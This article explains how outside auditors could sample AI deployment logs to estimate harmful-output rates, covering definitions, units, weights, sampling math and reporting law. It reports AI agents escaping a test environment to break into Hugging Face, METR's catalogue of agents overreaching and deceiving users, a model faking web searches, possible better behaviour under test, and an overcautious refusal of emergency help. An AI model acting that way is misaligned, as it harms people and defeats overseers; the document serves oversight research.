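# Third-party auditing of frontier AI deployment logs and estimation of harmful-output rates

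## Deployment logs and the inference an auditor draws from them

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude keep deployment logs, which record the prompts people send, the systems' outputs, the actions the systems take with tools, and data such as the time, model version and account type. An outside auditor could sample a company's log, label each sampled record as harmful or harmless, and estimate how often the whole service produces harmful outputs. An output counts as harmful if it meets a written definition of harm, whether or not it hurt anyone. The harmful-output rate is the number of harmful units (such as conversations) divided by the total number of units in a stated period.

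An auditor can easily calculate a harmful-output rate from deployment logs. The conditions that make the rate meaningful are harder to satisfy, and they depend largely on how the logs are created, who handles them and how long they last.

### One conversation, from message to record

When someone asks OpenAI's ChatGPT which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, OpenAI still holds the text of the question and answer after the user closes the window. It also collects data on which features the person uses, their time zone and country, the dates and times of access, and the type of device. If the question instead comes through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, the text goes by default into what OpenAI calls abuse monitoring logs. These logs may contain prompts, responses and data computed from them, such as classifier outputs.

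A classifier here is a program, often a language model, that scores text for one kind of violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how several classifiers, which are Claude models with special prompts or extra training, can run at once on an ongoing conversation, each checking for a different type of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. Anthropic may also warn the user or close the account. The stored output therefore comes from the model and its safeguards together, and an auditor who computes a rate from it learns little about how the model would have behaved without them.

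A flag from a classifier does not establish harm either. Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear-weapons misuse had flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second stage, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. A classifier could also flag the question about cleaning products when it is harmless, since a worried parent and a poisoner might type the same words.

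Few people are allowed to read the stored conversations. OpenAI lets authorized staff, and contractors under confidentiality duties, open consumer content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or troubleshoot, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Outside audits are not among these reasons. Anthropic applies a tighter rule to data from certain business customers of its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the retained conversations by default, a small set of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every such access. The access log shows who has read a conversation but not whether the store of conversations is complete, which matters more to an auditor.

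The last step is deletion, and its timing depends on the product and on what the classifiers found. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. API monitoring logs last up to 30 days by default. They may contain no customer text if the customer has zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for chats that users delete, but Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its classifier scores for up to seven. Because flagged chats can outlast ordinary ones, an auditor who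 examines the logs late may find flagged chats overrepresented relative to the original traffic, and may have no text left to check some scores against.

### An agent run

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps by calling tools. A company might ask one to merge duplicate entries in its customer database. In such work, the agent reads context, calls tools, reaches other software through connectors and changes the company's records (Tallam, 2026, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, reports that a typical run can include hundreds of tool calls and that these calls depend on or alter things outside the conversation.

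That last point makes an agent's log harder to judge than a chat. If an entry shows that the agent deleted forty rows, an auditor needs the database as it stood beforehand to tell whether the rows were duplicates. Williams and colleagues studied roughly 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees, and drew them only from traffic for which they had the full state of the code. Tallam proposes that every decision in a run should leave a structured, tamper-evident record from which an investigator can reconstruct what happened. The design has a working core, but developers' present logs may fall well short of it. For agents and the individual steps of a run, OpenAI's API keeps monitoring logs for 30 days and the working data until someone deletes it.

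Harm can also be spread across many steps or requests, and an auditor who labelled each one separately would miss much of it. Tallam is concerned with sequences of steps, each of which the agent had permission to take, that together do something nobody authorized. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its 30-day retention rule: some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and only someone who sees the requests together can spot the pattern. Anthropic monitors computer use, where Claude operates a computer for the user, by having its systems summarize activity in layers. People then review the users whose summaries look worrying.

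### What logs add to tests before release

Before releasing a model, developers test it on prompts they wrote or chose to be difficult or likely to provoke a failure. These tests show what someone can make the model do, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so for real users, because the testers decided how many prompts of each kind to include.

The rate of harmful outputs depends heavily on the mix of wordings users send, which the log records. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model reworded harmful queries in 25 ways each. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even though the meaning stayed the same. A test on one wording is therefore weak evidence about a service whose users send millions of wordings.

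Tests are also easy to tell from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues used a detector built on GPT-5.2 to sort test transcripts from real conversations. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. This makes it hard to dismiss the worry that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, though it does not prove that this happens.

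In their main experiment, the researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a not-yet-released model write the next reply. A grader model counted misbehaviour in the replies, and the team compared those counts with real traffic after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. But it greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate in real traffic was 35.2. Only a count in real traffic could expose an error that large. Another result also supports counting real traffic. On average, the method did not beat a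 naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model's logs.

OpenAI staff produced all these figures by running the company's own graders on its own records. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of volunteered conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a partial substitute for those records. Forecasts based on WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. That is respectable for old public data, but the researchers still needed the private records to measure the error.

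Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports a disagreement between two researchers about the value of randomly sampling real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, objects that random interactions do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Steinhardt is right about this, because a rate describes a past period, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. But auditors can still use logs for the narrower purpose of estimating how common a known kind of harm has been.

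### Developer, auditor, embedded evaluator, regulator

The developer trains the model, usually runs the service, and holds the logs, so everyone else depends on it for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits its proposal to developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It defines auditing as work by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor verifies the developer's claims, such as a published harm rate, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

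An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with some of its internal access, as Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026. An embedded evaluator may see far more than a visiting auditor but has less distance from the people under assessment. A regulator is a public authority that may demand records a developer would prefer to withhold, where the law allows it. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation and to a developer's internal safety work, not a replacement for either.

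Few agreed methods exist for any of them. The US standards agency NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems after release, and reported repeated calls for guidance on how to do it.

### A sample from an invented service

A hypothetical service handles 100 million conversations a month. The system produces a harmful output in 10,000 of them, or 1 in 10,000. The auditor wants to estimate that rate.

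The 100 million conversations are the population, which the estimate is meant to describe. The sampling frame is the list of records from which the auditor draws, and it can differ a lot from the population. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, business and API traffic, Codex, and any conversation with a file attached, and they say their rates best represent this filtered slice. Anyone who quoted those rates for everything OpenAI runs would be mistaking the frame for the population.

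A probability sample is one in which every record in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal. In the simplest design they are, and here the auditor gives each conversation a chance of 1 in 1,000, which yields about 100,000 conversations. Each of them stands for 1,000 in the frame. If 10 turn out to be harmful, the estimate, the auditor's calculated guess at the unknown figure, is

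10 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 10,000, or 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 harmful conversations in the month.

The auditor was a little lucky to hit the true figure exactly. Another sample from the same month might have contained 6 harmful conversations, or 15. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The auditor computes it with a method that, over many repeated samples, would give ranges containing the true value at least 95% of the time. For 10 harmful conversations in 100,000, a standard method (Clopper–Pearson) gives about 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000, or 4,800 to 18,400 harmful conversations in the month.

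The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it does not widen if the labels are wrong or if half the records never reached the auditor.

### The six premises

The auditor observes that 10 of 100,000 records drawn from a list were labeled "harmful" and concludes that about 1 in 10,000 of all the service's conversations that month were harmful. This inference requires six premises. A larger sample would narrow the interval around this estimate, but it would not make any of the premises true.

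1. The rate has a definition. Without one, two honest auditors can read the same log and report different numbers, because one counted messages and the other conversations.
2. The auditor drew the sample by known chances. Otherwise nobody can say how many unseen conversations each sampled one stands for.
3. The labels are right, or the auditor knows their error. Otherwise a few mistakes among the 9,999 harmless conversations in every 10,000 can swamp the single harmful one.
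4. The records still exist. Otherwise the estimate describes only the conversations that escaped deletion.
5. The records supplied are complete and unaltered. Otherwise the estimate can be far too low while the sample looks entirely normal.
6. The auditor may read the records and report the result. Otherwise there is no estimate, or there is one that nobody outside the developer ever learns.

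## What a harmful-output rate counts

An auditor who reports a rate of 1 in 10,000 has to say what the 1 is and what the 10,000 are. Suppose the log for a stated period contains N units. Give unit i a score hᵢ of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and a weight wᵢ for how much it should matter. The harmful-output rate is then

R = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N).

If every weight is 1, R is the number of harmful units divided by the number of all units. The auditor must choose the definition behind h, the unit that i stands for, the weights and the period. Each choice can change R several-fold even when the system's behavior is the same.

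### The definition and its cut-off

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described three ways AI outputs can hurt people. A user may want the output in order to harm someone else, as with a deepfake. A user may rely on wrong medical or legal advice. Or the output may be harmful in itself and unrequested, as when an avatar app produced nude images of women who had uploaded selfies. A definition of harmful output based on forbidden requests covers the deepfake but probably misses the bad advice and the nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to publish how they define and detect each category of harm and how often it occurs.

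Each category also needs a cut-off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether conversations with Claude could disempower users, meaning give them false beliefs, give them value judgments that are not really theirs, or lead them to act against their values. It used a four-step scale for false beliefs. A conversation is mild if, for example, Claude lets a minor factual error pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot or provides fabricated information. Read literally, the severe grade includes an invented court citation as well as a confirmed delusion, so a reader who assumes it covers only delusions will misread the resulting rate.

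Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 10,000 are severely harmful and another 190,000 are moderately harmful. Counting only the severe ones gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, while counting both gives 1 in 500. There may be no right cut-off, but an auditor can avoid choosing one by publishing the rate at every severity grade.

### The unit of count

Take the same month, with 100 million conversations, 10,000 of them harmful. Assume that the average conversation contains 10 replies from the system, for a total of 1 billion replies, that each harmful conversation contains two harmful replies, and that 20 million people used the service.

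| Unit | Harmful units | All units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 20,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| Conversation | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Monthly user, if 10,000 people had one harmful conversation each | 10,000 | 20 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Monthly user, if 1,000 people had ten each | 1,000 | 20 million | 1 in 20,000 |

If the company advertised 1 in 50,000 and a critic cited 1 in 2,000, both would be correct. The two rates for users also show that converting a rate per conversation into a rate per person requires knowing how concentrated the harm is.

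The best unit depends on the question. An engineer comparing two versions of a model probably wants the rate per reply, because replies are what the model produces. A health authority will want to know how many people are affected. To count people, the auditor has to link conversations to accounts, and even then one person may have several accounts or a family may share one. Sharma and colleagues could not link conversations because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts.

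The denominator can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Suppose the invented service signs up some large software companies and gains 100 million coding conversations a month, none of them harmful. Its rate halves to 1 in 20,000, although the people who were already at risk are no safer. Separate rates by topic would show that the drop came from the added coding conversations.

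### The weights

A reply in a private chat usually has one reader. A reply that someone posts online may have thousands, which is why social media companies often report harmful content as a share of views. Suppose users publish 100,000 of the month's conversations, and each published one attracts 1,000 further readers. That adds 100 million views to the 100 million by the users themselves. If 100 of the published conversations are harmful, the harmful views come to

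10,000 + 100 × 1,000 = 110,000 out of 200 million, or about 1 in 1,800.

The unweighted rate for the same month is 1 in 10,000. Weighting by views makes sense if the concern is public exposure, but deployment logs rarely contain view counts. Once a user has pasted a reply into an email, the developer cannot tell how many people read it. View weighting is practical mainly where people see outputs on the developer's own platform, for example through shared links or a public image feed.

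An auditor can also introduce weights by accident. An auditor who picks replies at random and then reads the whole conversation around each one will select long conversations more often than short ones. If harmful conversations in the invented service ran to 50 replies each, they would contain 500,000 of the 1 billion replies, and 1 in 2,000 of the auditor's picks would come from a harmful conversation. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

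### The period

A correct monthly rate can differ widely from the rates for shorter periods within the month. Suppose a faulty update causes 8,000 of the month's 10,000 harmful conversations in the three days before the developer withdraws it. If traffic is even, those three days contain 10 million conversations and have a rate of 1 in 1,250. The rate is 1 in 45,000 for the other 27 days and 1 in 10,000 for the whole month.

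Another problem with per-user rates is that they grow with the length of the period measured. Someone who uses a service for a year has more chances to encounter a harmful output than someone who uses it for a week. The share of users affected can therefore rise every month even if the rate per conversation stays flat.

Comparisons over time also need the same kind of record in each period. Sharma and colleagues saw moderate or severe disempowerment potential increase between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They saw this increase only in conversations on which users had left feedback, and they note that the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

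### Harmful outputs, incidents and harm to people

A harmful output need not hurt anyone, and a system can hurt someone without producing an output that looks harmful. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its authorization, as the relevant law or policy defines it. The following cases (the first three are invented) show how harmful outputs, actual harm and incidents can differ.

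A harmful-output rate is meant to measure how often a system gives out harmful text, so an auditor should count such an output even if nobody is harmed. Suppose a student asks a chatbot, out of curiosity, how to make a nerve agent, and it supplies a workable method that the student never uses. Under a definition that requires damage, this is not an incident, but the auditor should still count the output because the next person to receive it may want to use the method. The definition of a harmful output also has to say whether the output counts if the same method is in any university library.

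In the next case, a man who distrusts his neighbors asks a chatbot over six weeks whether a noise or a parked car seems odd. Each time, the chatbot mildly agrees that it might be worth keeping an eye on. By the end, the man is certain that he is the target of a conspiracy, yet a labeler who read any one of the replies would pass it. OpenAI likewise says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. The rate per reply is zero, and the rate per conversation may be too. The harm appears only if the unit is a user followed for several weeks. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal it, because people may enjoy such agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

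A refusal can also cause harm. A father types that his daughter has swallowed drain cleaner and asks what to do, and the system declines to discuss dangerous chemicals. A classifier for forbidden content would score this reply as safe. If the delay makes the girl's injuries worse, the reply contributed to serious harm. An auditor can count it only if the definition of harmful output includes failures to help.

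In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents joined the attack. An auditor could therefore count the event as one incident, about 700 agent runs or roughly 17,600 actions. An audit could also leave it out entirely. An auditor who labels only text would overlook the harm because it came from actions with tools, and a rate for customer traffic would exclude it because no customer was involved.

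### The rates that OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It gives each estimate both as a share of users and as a share of messages.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
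|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The per-user figures are three to seven times the per-message ones. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, of whom 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

The suicide row mixes two definitions. The figure for users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit indicators and includes suicidal thoughts. The gap between 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages therefore reflects the different definitions as well as the change of unit. The rows can't be added together, because OpenAI says that some users and messages show more than one sign. A monthly figure also can't be calculated from a weekly one. If the same 800 million people used ChatGPT every week for four weeks,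 the share showing signs of suicidal planning at least once could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they were the same people each week, to 0.6%, if they were different people each week.

A more basic limit is that the table describes users, and a harmful-output rate has to describe what ChatGPT said to them. Someone in crisis may get an excellent reply. To get from one to the other, an auditor would multiply two shares:

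harmful replies ÷ all replies = (replies to people showing signs ÷ all replies) × (bad replies to them ÷ all replies to them).

OpenAI published a rough equivalent of the first share. For the second, it reported only that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common after an update to GPT-5, depending on the type of conversation. This doesn't give the share itself, since a 65% reduction could be a fall from 30% to 10.5% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI did publish absolute scores on test conversations (the updated model met its standards in 91% of those about self-harm and suicide, for example), but it deliberately chose hard cases, so those scores don't provide the second share either. The publication therefore doesn't give a harmful-output rate.

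OpenAI wrote the definitions and says it reviews them with outside mental health experts. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project by writing ideal answers, analyzing responses or rating them. Those who judged whether a response was desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI describes no outside check of the figures in the table. It calls them initial estimates, says they may change materially, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

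Anthropic's figures come closer to a harmful-output rate. Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was less common, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. The grader's errors matter a good deal for events this rare. They also found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. Like OpenAI's figures, this rate describes the state of users rather than how Claude treated them.

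The researchers graded each conversation's potential for distortion because a transcript usually doesn't show what a person went on to believe or do. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, they then looked for evidence that the distortion had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgments in none. Some of the confirmed cases may have been only moderate, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 to get about 60% does not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm. The researchers regard the confirmed rates as likely lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

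The rates also leave out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The screening step removed these on the reasoning that Claude should not empower such a user. If a swindler got Claude to write a convincing lie for his victim, the conversation would not add to the numerator, even though the victim might well end up with distorted beliefs. This exclusion is defensible in a study of how Claude affects its own users, but it means the figure should not be quoted as a general rate of harm.

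Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two came from the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. Outsiders therefore helped produce the study, but a co-author cannot also audit it. The team published its grading prompts, so another researcher with access to a different developer's log could apply the same definitions to it, which OpenAI's post does not make possible.

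For now, OpenAI's 0.01% for psychosis and mania cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.076% for distorted beliefs. OpenAI's figure is a share of messages and describes users, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations and describes Claude's answers to users. The difference therefore doesn't show that Claude is seven times more dangerous.

### METR's 44 incidents

Some of the best-known evidence on misbehaving AI agents consists of counts without rates. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this).

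Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own capability tests. METR chose the most interesting ones from a quick review in which it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

Nobody can turn these 44 cases into a rate, because there is no count of the agent runs they came from. METR's selection also left out an unknown number of other cases, so the rate would be at least 1 in 1,000 if there were 44,000 runs, and at least 1 in a million if there were 44 million. The list is also weak evidence of which company's agents behave worst. METR included public cases only if someone had described them in enough detail, and a company that published nothing about its agents would have contributed none.

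METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The same caution applies to its most reassuring finding, that no agent on the list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, because an agent that had done so would have been much less likely to be listed.

The list is still good evidence of what agents can do, because one well-documented case is enough to show that, however many runs there were. In 25 cases the agent combined overreach with deception, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically, The Decoder reports. That would give a better count of incidents, but the developer would also have to publish the number of runs for anyone else to calculate a rate.

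Catalogs built from news stories use an even looser unit. The OECD's monitor distinguishes an incident, in which harm occurred, from a hazard. In March 2026, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) treated a single story covering hundreds of separate cases as one incident.

### What California requires developers to report

Official incident reports might seem a sounder basis, since the law can compel developers to file them. California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial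 copy of the law, lists four types of event:

1. unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

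The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that people can readily find elsewhere.

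The attack on Hugging Face tested the definition within a year. At a state hearing on August 10, 2026, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The legal think tank LawAI found that the first three of the four types did not apply. It said the attack might meet some elements of the fourth, but it was far less clear that it met all of them. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to widen the law. Developers would then have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

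If agents can break into another company without triggering a report, ordinary harmful conversations are unlikely to trigger one. The hypothetical service could have all 10,000 of its harmful conversations, and one of those users could die after following the system's advice, without any stolen weights, loss of control, deception of the developer or catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. The service would probably have nothing to report, so a count of zero under the law is compatible with almost any harmful-output rate.

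A change in the count would be nearly as hard to interpret. A report exists only if an event meets the definition and the developer discovers and reports it. Suppose 40 events qualify in one year and developers discover and report a quarter of them, or 10. The next year only 20 qualify, but monitoring has improved and developers report them all. The number of reports has doubled even though there were half as many events. A wider definition like the one OpenAI proposes could also raise the count without any change in how models behave.

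SB 53 also makes it difficult for outsiders to supply the missing denominator. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn how many incidents there were, but they will not be able to match them to a particular company's traffic. The law is meant to alert officials to grave events, and it may still do that well.

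## Sampling designs for rare harmful outputs

In a simple random sample, where every record has the same chance of selection, an auditor who draws n conversations and finds x harmful ones estimates the rate as p̂ = x ÷ n. The count x follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a coin, except that this coin comes up heads with probability p, the true rate. When x is reasonably large, about 95% of samples put the true rate inside

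p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n).

Wrong labels need a separate correction.

### How many conversations an auditor has to read

If 1 in 10,000 conversations on a service is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains one harmful conversation on average, but about 37% of such samples contain none, since (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. An auditor who finds exactly one still can't estimate the rate precisely. The normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 3 in 10,000, which includes impossible negative rates. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so its upper limit is more than 200 times its lower limit.

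Suppose the auditor wants an interval of plus or minus 20% of the rate, or 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. Because p is tiny, 1 − p is practically 1, and the half-width of the interval is 1.96 × √(p ÷ n). Setting this equal to 0.2p gives

n = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ÷ p ≈ 96 ÷ p = 960,000.

If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a random sample of 960,000 would contain about 96 harmful ones. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval, as a share of the estimated rate, is roughly 1.96 ÷ √x, where x is the number of harmful conversations in the sample. This sample would therefore give an interval of plus or minus 20%. Narrowing it to plus or minus 10% would take about 384 harmful conversations, or a sample of 3.84 million. At a minute per conversation, reading even the smaller sample would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years for one full-time reader. The required sample size doesn't depend on the service's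 total number of conversations, as long as the sample is a small fraction of them.

### A sample with no harmful records

A clean sample still puts a limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n draws are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, if an auditor reads 10,000 conversations and finds no harm, the developer can claim only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. On the hypothetical service, that would allow up to 30,000 harmful conversations a month, three times the true number. Supporting a claim of less than 1 in a million would take 3 million conversations with no harm found.

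An auditor can use the same arithmetic to work out in advance what a sample can detect. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models answer roughly 100,000 prompts from the public WildChat collection. They note that a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

The rule of three is a poor approximation in very small samples. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested how often AI agents damage a database when they repeat the same task. In the main test, five model-task pairings caused damage, but none did so on every run. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, on the share of damage-causing pairings that cause damage on every run. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

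### Sampling by classifier score

If the developer already runs classifiers that score conversations for risk, the auditor can use those scores to find rare harmful conversations while reading fewer harmless ones. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the sampling frame into strata by risk score and samples each stratum at its own rate.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of the hypothetical service's conversations and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The auditor labels 5,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones.

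| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500,000 | 99.5 million |
| Harmful conversations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share | 1.8% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Labels | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19,900 |
| Harmful records expected in the sample | 90 | 0.05 |

The auditor can't simply pool the labels. Ninety harmful records in 10,000 would be a rate of 0.9%, ninety times too high, because half the labels come from a group that makes up 0.5% of the traffic. Each record has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If πᵢ is that chance for record i, hᵢ is 1 for a harmful record and 0 for a harmless one, and N is the size of the frame, the estimate is

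R̂ = (1 ÷ N) × (sum of hᵢ ÷ πᵢ over the sampled records).

Each flagged record in the sample represents 100 conversations, and each unflagged record represents 19,900. With 90 harmful flagged records and no harmful unflagged ones, the estimate is 90 × 100 = 9,000 harmful conversations, or 0.9 in 10,000. Weighting each stratum's rate by its share of traffic gives the same result, R̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂, where W₁ = 0.005 and W₂ = 0.995 are the flagged and unflagged shares of traffic, and p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the fractions of sampled records in each stratum that are harmful.

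For the flagged part, the 5,000 labels give an estimated harmful share of 1.8%, plus or minus about 0.37 percentage points. This is a relative precision of 20%. A simple random sample of the whole service needed 960,000 labels to reach the same relative precision.

The uncertainty in the total depends on both strata, through the variance

Var(R̂) = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labels. In this case the unflagged stratum contributes 96% of the variance, even though it holds only a tenth of the harm. The split of labels that minimizes the variance, known as Neyman allocation, makes each stratum's number of labels proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). Here it puts about 17% of labels in the flagged stratum and 83% in the unflagged one. With that split, an interval of plus or minus 20% takes roughly 140,000 labels, a seventh of what the simple random sample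 needs. It is still a lot of reading.

Neyman allocation also requires knowing the rates the auditor is trying to estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for this reason and instead allocate labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. Proportional allocation is safe, but it barely reduces the variance for harms this rare. Of 10,000 labels, 50 would go to the flagged stratum, and the variance would be less than 2% lower than that of a simple random sample.

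Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's method makes up for this by also favoring high-scoring records within each stratum and weighting them down afterwards. They tested it on the errors of ordinary classification models. On one set of handwritten digits, with 100 labels, simple random sampling had about nine times the mean squared error of their method. On another set of digits, favoring high scores without strata did better than their method. The lowest error rate in their tests was 0.44%, which is 44 times the harmful-output rate of the invented service, so gains this large may not carry over to it.

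An auditor who has labels from an earlier month can use them to guess the rates and set the allocation. A bad guess widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights come from the actual chances of selection.

### Harms the classifier does not recognize

If an auditor labels 5,000 conversations from the unflagged stratum, where the true harmful rate is about 1 in 100,000, there is a 95% chance that none will be harmful. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in 5,000, or 6 in 10,000, for the stratum's rate. Because the stratum contains almost all of the service's conversations, this bound is about six times the true overall rate and is consistent with nearly 60,000 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 labels with no harmful conversations among them.

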